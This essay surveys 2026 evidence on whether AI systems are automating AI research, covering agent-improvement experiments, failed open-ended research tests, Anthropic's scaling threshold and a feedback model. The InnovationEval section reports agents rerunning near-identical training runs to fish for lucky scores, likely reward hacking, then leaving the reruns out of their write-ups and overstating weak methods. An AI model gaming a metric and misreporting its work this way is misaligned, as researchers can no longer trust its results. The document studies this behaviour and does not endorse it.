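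Srikanth and colleagues then tested directly whether an improved agent was better at making further improvements, in what they called an "ignition test". They used the best research agent from the first half of the run as a new rewriter and compared it with the old rewriter, the staff's agent. Both started from the same code and had 50 steps in each of three runs. The average final scores were 0.780 for the new rewriter and 0.782 for the old one. The new rewriter got close to its final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the old one, so it may be faster. But the researchers consider the result inconclusive and say it would be prohibitively expensive to do enough runs to settle the question.

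So AIDE² produced a better research agent but did not show that this agent was better at improving agents. Still, it is a respectable result that an agent written by AI took over that job from one built by people without an obvious loss. The test may also have left little room for higher scores. The original run had ended at almost the same score, 0.778, and if the tasks don't allow much more than that, an agent that was better at the job might only reach that score sooner.

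### Training another model

These experiments on agent code left the language models themselves unchanged. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built at Amazon, that changed a model's training. The researchers used it to post-train a version of NVIDIA's open Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The goal came from an NVIDIA competition in solving logic puzzles, and the competition's public leaderboard served as the grader.

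People first prepared and checked a base model, the code for building training data, and the programs for training and testing. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from fresh copies of this material. One left its copy unchanged, to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round, under rules it could not change. Nobody intervened after the first round started, but people had already redesigned the system once, after a version with separate agents for data, training and evaluation failed.

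The leaderboard score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, just below the best human entry at 0.87. That put the model eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. In the third round, the agents raised their internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, largely by training for one type of puzzle the model was weak at, but the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The fourth round used new instructions to treat internal gains with suspicion. The internal score then fell to 0.89, and the leaderboard score reached its high of 0.86.

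This is good evidence that agents can manage a demanding training project and change their approach when a measure turns out to be misleading. It is less clear whether the gain is general. The system used leaderboard scores to decide what to try next, so the leaderboard was a weaker check than a benchmark the system had never used. Shi and colleagues also ran the campaign only once, on one family of puzzles. They later used the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results at those sizes to compare with.

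The improved Nemotron model was never used to improve anything, so the project cannot show that it was better at making improvements. The search instructions did change, but the gains from round to round don't show that the later instructions were better, because later rounds also started with the best training settings found so far. Researchers could test the instructions fairly by running the first and last sets from the same starting point, with the same computing time, and comparing the resulting models.

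Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are agents that look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had them work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, receive a score and share the result with the others.

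The researchers chose the problems and the benchmarks. They banned the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

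Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of these, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The contest was uneven, as the paper acknowledges. The people submitted their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could adjust theirs after every result. The agents' best score was the highest of about 150, so luck will have inflated it. For three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

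I find another comparison in the same paper more informative.

Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Once people had defined the problem and how to score results, the agents didn't seem to need human advice on which directions to try.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, although the early version had already had some safety training and Sonnet's task was to raise the score on that same audit.

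This case also looks the most like an AI building its successor, but it provides little evidence about whether one AI can make another better at improving AI. Sonnet's training made Opus 4.8 behave more safely, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether it made Opus better at research. Opus was already the stronger model before Sonnet began training it.

### Whether any of this is new

Peter Bentley told Live Science that self-improving programs have existed for decades. His two examples were reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random variations on a solution and keeps the best ones. The history supports his claim. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) traces research on self-improving programs back to 1987. By 2017, programs had become superhuman at Go and chess by playing against themselves. AlphaEvolve is a form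 of evolutionary computation in which language models propose the variations.

Unlike earlier self-improving programs, the newer systems alter the training of general models. A chess program that improves by playing itself still cannot write the training code for the next chess program. Gemini and Claude can do that kind of work, so a better version could, in principle, help produce the one after it. The newer systems can also make a wider range of changes. Older tools for automating machine learning mostly adjusted settings from a list that people had drawn up, while the agents in A-Evolve-Training could rewrite the code that prepared the training data.

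This reply answers the claim that nothing has changed, but it only shows that a loop is possible. To show that the loop strengthens itself, researchers would have to use the improved model as the improver and compare how well it does that job with how well the old model did. Neither the AlphaEvolve kernel work nor the two model-training projects included such a comparison.

Bentley's demand that a self-improving system also enhance its own hardware seems too strict, because an agent could pass the better-improver test on the same chips as its predecessor. AlphaEvolve has, however, contributed a change to an upcoming Google chip. Bentley's stronger point is that the real challenge is to do the research for a more powerful successor without relying on human expertise. In all of these cases, people chose the goal and supplied the grader.

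Even researchers optimistic about self-improvement don't claim that anyone has met this challenge. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) reports that Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. Schlak also notes that Clune co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such an AI.

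In the same article, Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, says the main gap is verification. He argues that if an AI cannot tell whether its own work is good, the loop may stop after one round. A-Evolve-Training nearly ran into this problem in its third round, when the agents' internal score kept rising after it had stopped being a useful guide. The agents could adjust their approach because the competition gave them a second score to compare it with.

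## The case that it has not begun: failed research projects and steady overall progress

In the published cases, people told the agents what to improve and gave them a score to measure the improvement. Before calling such work research, sceptics would expect an agent to take on an open question and produce a result that specialists accept. They would also expect overall AI progress to have sped up as agents took over more of the work. Several groups tested the first expectation in 2026, and the agents did badly. The evidence on overall progress also favoured the sceptics until the autumn, but it has become much less clear since.

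### Rediscovering a training method

Testing whether an AI can make a discovery is hard because nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find. Epoch AI's InnovationEval avoids this problem by using a discovery that people had already made but that the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test's first results.

The hidden discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning for programming, a model gets a score of zero when its program fails the tests. The score doesn't show which of several hundred words and symbols caused the failure, but the computer has often produced an error message that helps locate it. SDPO gives the model its own attempt together with that message. With this extra information, the model rates some parts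 of the attempt as less likely to be right. SDPO then trains the model to make those better-informed choices without the message. The method needs no stronger model as a teacher.

Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Epoch then compared their gains with those in a paper by human researchers, which the agents could not look up because they had no internet access.

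Neither agent came close to matching the human method. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, and Sol's brought a small one, which Owen and Bye put at either 35 or 15 percent of the human method's gain. The higher figure is generous because it leaves out how much Sol's method slowed down training. The lower one compares scores after similar amounts of training time and counts only the changes that fell within the task. It is more useful, since a company with a limited number of chips cares about what a method achieves in a given time. Neither figure is evidence of originality, because Sol seems to have got its gain by copying older methods it already had access to.

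Epoch discarded some of the agents' reported results. When their ideas didn't work, both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a method's score typically varies by about a point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised this and continued anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, but they leave open how much of it was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

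In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the scores, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. A researcher who received these reports would have had to check every result before using any of them, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the project.

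Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch finished its write-up. The SDPO paper was probably in both models' training data, so they no longer had to discover the method. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper and ran it again. None of these attempts matched the published result.

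These extra runs tested whether agents could make an idea work once they had it. If they lacked only good ideas, they should have done well. They also had a score to work towards, so the lack of a grader can't fully explain their failure. However, published results can be hard for people to reproduce too. To judge how poorly the agents did, Epoch would need human researchers to attempt the same reconstruction on the same budget.

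### Two papers that the original authors rejected

An agent that misses one particular method might still find something else worth knowing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July 2026 study by Peter Kirgis and colleagues that gave agents more freedom to do so. Kirgis's team asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down the main question each paper set out to answer. Agents then had six days to investigate the questions and write their own papers, and the original researchers reviewed the results. The team calls this a "shadow evaluation". Because the human papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

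R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the human papers were submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had web access, computing credits and $3,000 each to spend on calls to AI models. On the conference's six-point scale, one agent's paper got a two (reject) and the other a one (strong reject). One reviewer, David Africa, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Both reviewers complained that the writing hid what the agent had done.

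The agents were competent at much of the work. They read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers without help. They also proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers. But they dropped those directions after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. After that, neither agent fundamentally changed its approach.

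The researchers had told the agents to get regular reviews from AI tools, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. When the reviews disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. One agent declared its project finished seven hours early. The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

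When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw the same kinds of failure, so the problem was not specific to Claude. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that the study has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so a rejection does not by itself show that no research took place. The reviewers' specific complaints about the experiments are stronger evidence than their scores.

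Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a newer and larger benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems from Synthetic Sciences. Agents get 12 hours and powerful NVIDIA chips, and must devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target. The tasks are much shorter than the projects in the other two studies, but the result suggests that agents still struggled with open-ended work in November 2026.

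All of these tests measure what agents can do alone. An agent that fails by itself could still save a researcher weeks if she picks the direction and notices when the work goes wrong. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR reached a similar view of his company, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own but that development could accelerate further. The failed projects are therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that AI can replace researchers than against the claim that it speeds them up.

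### A steady pace since 2024

If AI were making research much faster, the models should eventually improve faster too. The usual measure of this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, about 90 percent faster than before. Its later estimate, for September 2024 to the start of September 2026, was about 14 points a year. So progress sped up in 2024 and then stayed roughly steady for the next two years.

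This timing makes it harder to credit AI with the speed-up. While Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it, the best public models kept improving at about the same pace. Companies were also buying more chips during this time, which should have helped too.

Ramez Naam made this kind of argument in his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would be surprising if each generation of models were making the next one much better at research. But OpenAI reported in November that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, though changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

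Naam also questioned whether one of Anthropic's biggest recent gains was as large as it looked. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier trend, a jump that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines. Anthropic computes its own version of the index and may tune its models more closely to its own tests, which would inflate the score compared with Epoch's. Naam reportedly used a Claude model to make the Mythos score comparable with public ones. The article also raises the possibility that Mythos was much larger than its predecessors. In that case, the jump would have come from extra compute, and later models could improve more slowly.

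Data like this can easily seem to show an acceleration when there isn't one. Epoch AI guards against this by fitting eight curves to the same scores, starting with a straight line, which would mean a constant rate of progress. It repeats this with four ways of choosing the data points. One counts only models that set a new record. Another fills in the days between records, because companies that release models more often can otherwise appear to be progressing faster.

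Even a carefully fitted trend can miss a recent change. The top score usually rises 14 points a year, so three months at double that pace would raise it by only 3.5 points more than expected. One unusually good or bad model could hide a difference of that size, so a steady trend in public scores up to September does not rule out an acceleration that began in the summer.

### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling

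Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets an upper threshold for AI research. A model reaches it by fully automating that research or by doubling the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic must apply the threshold if it observes a doubling or expects one.

For most of 2026, Anthropic said that it had not reached this point. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's early case for this, made in February, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR criticised the size and wording of the staff survey that formed part of the case, and the coarseness of its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before full automation.

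In August, Anthropic still did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). But it had become less confident, because its models were scoring close to the maximum on its most concrete tests, which could no longer measure improvement. In its September safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, thezvi reports, and again did not declare the threshold met. It gave a figure of 1.7 times in the document for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae.

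In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the parts of the new safety document on acceleration.

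In that document, Anthropic said that a "change of slope" fits the recent rise in its scores better than its earlier explanation, a one-time jump. After a one-time jump, such as a move to a larger model, progress returns to its old pace from a higher starting point, whereas after a change of slope it continues at a faster pace. Anthropic's best estimate was that its models were improving 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Even so, it concluded that using the model internally did not double its overall progress.

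Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He points out that 32 of Anthropic's 100 fits of the trend gave a doubling or more, so the company cannot be confident that the figure is below two. That is a fair objection to claims of certainty about the pace. But the threshold is about how much of the pace is due to AI, and the 1.88 figure includes every cause.

On a scale where Anthropic's earlier pace is 100, its current pace is 188. If METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is right, AI accounts for about 70 of the extra 88 points. Without them, Anthropic would be moving at roughly 118, so AI would be making it about 1.6 times as fast. However, AI was already helping in the earlier period. If it contributed 24 of the original 100 points, the current pace without any AI would be 94, and AI would have doubled it. Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold may therefore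 depend on how much Claude was helping before October 2025, which nobody has measured well.

METR's 80 percent figure is very uncertain. METR found no single piece of evidence that settled the matter, and it says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and a gain for one person does not carry over to the whole company.

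Anthropic changed its formal position the day after it released Mythos 5.2, when it updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. thezvi quotes the new passage, in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold. It based that decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Sceptics can therefore no longer cite Anthropic's position as a clear no, although the company still has not said that any existing model has doubled its progress.

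### Whether the change extends beyond Anthropic

All of the new evidence for a faster pace comes from one company, and part of it depends on models that outsiders cannot use. According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that a reader who looked only at public models could still see a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made the single-step explanation much harder to defend.

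Unlike outside analysts, METR had seen Anthropic's figures when it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, so a one-off increase in model size is unlikely to explain the whole change. But METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. It used to trail OpenAI, but Epoch's index puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about level, and Mowshowitz suggests in thezvi that this could explain at least some of the change in Anthropic's trend. A company that is behind can improve faster than the leader for a while by adopting methods others have already found. If the frontier rises 14 points in a year and a company closes an eight-point gap in that time, its models improve by 22 points, about 1.6 times as fast as the frontier, even though the frontier has not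 sped up.

If Anthropic had previously improved at the same pace as the frontier, a full year at 1.9 times that pace would have closed a gap of almost 13 points, or nearly a year of progress. Unless the company had been that far behind, something other than catching up must have contributed.

OpenAI's figures would be the natural check, because a company that was already ahead could not have sped up by catching up. OpenAI now publishes its own version of the index, but it does not yet support either side. It has too few data points, thezvi notes, to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is on the old trend or above it. The index also puts Astra only slightly above the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, although several other tests found substantial differences between them.

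### What would answer the sceptics

People who think AI has begun to do AI research have several replies to the evidence against them.

They can fairly say that InnovationEval tested only one hidden method. Epoch also compared the agents with a human project that was published because it worked, and left out the many that lead nowhere. This reply would be convincing if researchers repeated the test with dozens of methods the models had not seen, gave human teams the same budgets, and found that the agents succeeded about as often as people did. The failure on SDPO would then look like bad luck. The shadow evaluations need a similarly large sample and human comparison, with reviewers who don't know which papers an AI wrote.

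Newer models may do better. In an assessment that thezvi quotes from the Mythos 5.2 document, METR notes that the model solves a clear majority of the tasks in an Anthropic benchmark, each of which represents about a month of unpublished academic work. If independent testers confirmed this, the failures of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would be weak evidence about current models. But the benchmark is Anthropic's own, and a research task with a known answer is easier to check than an open project. METR still considered it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate Anthropic's research.

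Another reply is that public scores lag behind the companies' internal models. This is clearly true of Anthropic, since METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the model the company eventually released. But a constant delay of, say, six months would hide an acceleration for only six months. The reply therefore works only if the acceleration is recent or the delay is growing. If it is right, the public index should start to rise noticeably faster than 14 points a year as the internal models, or their successors, come out.

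METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are improving rapidly on capabilities that matter for AI research, and that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Rapid improvement is not necessarily accelerating, though, and tests on which models already score near the maximum are poorly suited to showing whether it is.

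AI could still be helping a lot despite the steady pace of progress if research problems are getting harder. Without agents, progress might have slowed after 2024. This could well be true, but the steady pace cannot confirm it, because it would look the same if the problems had stayed equally hard and AI had contributed nothing.

To support it, a company would need to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. It could have some teams work without the latest agents for several months, with the same number of chips and similar projects as other teams, and compare how much each group improved its models. It could also compare the hours of human work and the experimental compute needed for a gain of a given size in 2024 and in 2026. The second approach is more realistic, because a company that believes its agents are speeding up research has a commercial reason not to take them away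 from some of its researchers.

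## The view that the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that AI's feedback into AI research is strong enough yet to keep progress accelerating without more staff and chips. They base this on the product of three numbers, the least certain of which is how much a more capable AI adds to research.

### How research feeds back into research

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a company needs to reach a given level of capability. If the company needs half as much as before, its efficiency has doubled. The gains can be very large. Training a model to the level of GPT-2 took about 700 times less time in 2026 than in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2.

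Research raises efficiency, but each discovery can also make the next one easier, by giving researchers a better tool, or harder, by using up one of the easier ideas. Economists describe such effects with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by one percent. In established industries such as agriculture and semiconductors, a one percent larger stock of discoveries leads to well under one percent more new discoveries from the same researchers. Steady progress in those industries has therefore taken more and more research.

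AI adds another route. Higher efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips, and the more capable model can do more of the research that raises efficiency. To measure this loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. Three elasticities then describe one trip around the loop:

- The return to research is how much efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one percent, allowing for the fact that discoveries get harder.
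- The response of research effort to capability is how much research effort rises when AI becomes one percent more capable.
- The response of capability to efficiency is how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises by one percent.

The acceleration sustains itself if the three multiply to more than one:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

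If the product is 0.5, a one percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of half a percent, then a quarter, and soon almost nothing. If the product is 1.2, the further gains are 1.2 percent, 1.44 percent and so on. At exactly one, progress continues at a steady rate. The condition applies only to a single moment, because any of the elasticities can change as AI improves. This version also leaves out the slower loop in which better AI brings in more revenue to spend on chips.

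### The threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works as long as efficiency has grown fairly steadily. They use an estimate that the compute companies need to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. They estimate that research effort also triples each year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The two growth rates are equal, so the estimated return to research is 1.

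To estimate the response of capability to efficiency, they measure capability on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. They assume that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute, since either lets a company train the equivalent of a larger model. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 ECI points higher. They use a scale on which each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor, which gives a response of 6.5. Another scale would not change the conclusion, because it would raise one of the two responses that involve capability and lower the other to match.

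That leaves the response of research effort to capability, for which they have almost no evidence. They treat it as an unknown, x, and ask how large it would have to be:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

The answer is about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

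They estimate the real figure by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 (ln is the natural logarithm), or about 9 percent per point. An average of 15 percent per point would have required roughly a twelvefold rise over the same 16 points.

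In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a feedback that falls well short of sustaining itself could still more than double the long-run growth in efficiency that staff and chips would produce without it, though they don't state this result themselves. At 9 percent per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. A one percent gain in efficiency would then bring another 0.56 percent, then another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent.

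The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI's usefulness changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Because the latest ECI points could be worth more than 9 percent each, the researchers don't rule out that a self-sustaining acceleration is near.

They also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort without asking people how productive they feel. If a company spends sensibly, the share of its research budget that goes to running agents shows how much its research depends on them. Multiplying this share by the value of one ECI point, measured as an equivalent percentage increase in copies of the agent, gives the response. Older estimates imply that one point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies.

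If the figure is 30 percent, agents would have to take up about half of all R&D spending before one point added 15 percent to research effort. If it is 15 percent, even the entire budget would fall just short. The paper gives the method and the range, but not these results. No company publishes the share of its R&D spending that goes to agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started out tiny. The range is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks, so this method only loosely supports the view that the feedback is too weak.

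### How much AI speeds up people's work

Of all the numbers in the calculation, the fourfold uplift deserves the most suspicion, because it is what people said about themselves.

The best evidence that people misjudge their own uplift comes from METR's early-2025 randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on well-known software projects to which they regularly contributed. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer with it, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them about 20 percent.

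The slowdown has ended because the tools have improved greatly. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and newer agents. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers from the earlier trial and by 4 percent for new recruits, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it, and one finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more reluctant. The trial was therefore likely to miss the people and tasks that gain the most from AI. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task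 had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was three times. For value, it was between 1.4 and two times, depending on how METR worded the question.

The gap between task speedup and added value makes sense if people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That task went many times faster, but her project may be hardly any further along. Added value is much closer than task speedup to what the feedback condition requires.

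Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the questions about value. METR could review public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

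Logs of people's work with agents have a similar problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that the tasks seven METR technical staff did with Claude Code would have taken them about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The analyst regarded this as a soft upper limit on their true uplift and thought their productivity had risen by substantially less.

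Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll of 130 people. METR suspects that staff answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. If so, they count the dashboards at full value, and the poll is closer to METR's question about speed than to its questions about value. METR's range for value would give only about 2 to 4 percent per ECI point over the same 16 points. However, most of METR's respondents were not frontier AI researchers, so their gains may differ from those at Anthropic.

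### From faster coding to more research

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff based on what they produce instead of what they say. He started from the company's report that they now merge eight times as much code per person. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula, total output then rises with the square root of the amount of code, so the researchers would be about 2.8 times as productive.

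The formula assumes a particular degree to which extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa shows that the estimated uplift hardly depends on this assumption. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time away from coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made them more than 20 times as fast at it, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all day coding, and a fourfold speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The uplift is about 2.8 in one case and 3.1 in the other.

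Other assumptions matter more. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. It falls to about two if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, as METR's first trial tentatively suggests. Researchers may also be writing code that isn't very useful, perhaps because working with agents is fun. But even a modest gain outside coding would push the estimate back up. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, which would be about 6 percent per ECI point, though some of his colleagues disagree.

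An uplift of 2.5 still doesn't mean 2.5 times as much research effort, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour counts for 55 percent of the speed of research and compute for 45 percent. Under that formula, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research only about 1.8 times, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5. The fourfold uplift in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation becomes about 2.1 times as much research effort, or roughly 5 percent per point instead of 9. They accept in general that research effort rises by less than uplift on people's own tasks, but they used the full fourfold figure in their comparison, so correcting it strengthens their conclusion.

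The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported to METR in the autumn does not show that the threshold was met, even though it matches the twelvefold rise the threshold requires. The internal model they were using is newer than Opus 4.8 and probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would bring the average gain per point back below 15 percent.

The evidence on whether the feedback is strengthening is mixed. Respondents to METR's survey put the value of AI to their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, this multiple grew by about 3 percent per point in the past year and would grow by less than 2 percent per point in the coming one, so respondents did not expect the feedback to get stronger.

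Anthropic's data on code output suggest otherwise. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. By Kwa's square-root rule, the uplift rose from about 1.6 to 2.8 in half a year. But Mythos Preview, which scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend, arrived in the same period, so the uplift per ECI point may have risen much less than the uplift itself.

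### How easily the answer changes

The uplift studies suggest that 9 percent is too high. The 15 percent threshold could also be too high, in which case the feedback might be strong enough to sustain itself.

The threefold yearly growth in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues used covers only pretraining. They also list two estimates for training as a whole, one of 3.5-fold growth and the other, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, of tenfold growth. They did not work out what these would do to the threshold, but it is easy to put them into the condition while keeping the response of capability at 6.5:

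| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | 3x | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10x | 5x | 1.4 | 11% |
| 10x | 10x | 1.0 | 15% |

Changing one disputed growth rate is enough to reverse this conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate, and the acceleration would already be self-sustaining.

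Faster growth in research effort reverses it again, because the same gain in efficiency then took more work. The threshold rises back above 9 percent if effort grows more than about 3.7-fold a year, which is quite possible now that companies run so many agents. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's 100-fold figure implies effort is now growing much faster than the threefold rate they used. They kept that rate because agents probably still account for a small share of spending, and because the efficiency estimate dates from 2024.

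The 7 percent threshold also fits poorly with how fast models have improved. With a response of 6.5, tenfold annual growth in efficiency would alone add about 15 ECI points a year. The best public scores have risen by only 14 or 15 points a year, so larger training runs would have added nothing, even though training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the long run. If both growth rates are right, the response of capability must be closer to 3.8 than to 6.5. The threshold would then be about 12 or 13 percent, again above the estimate.

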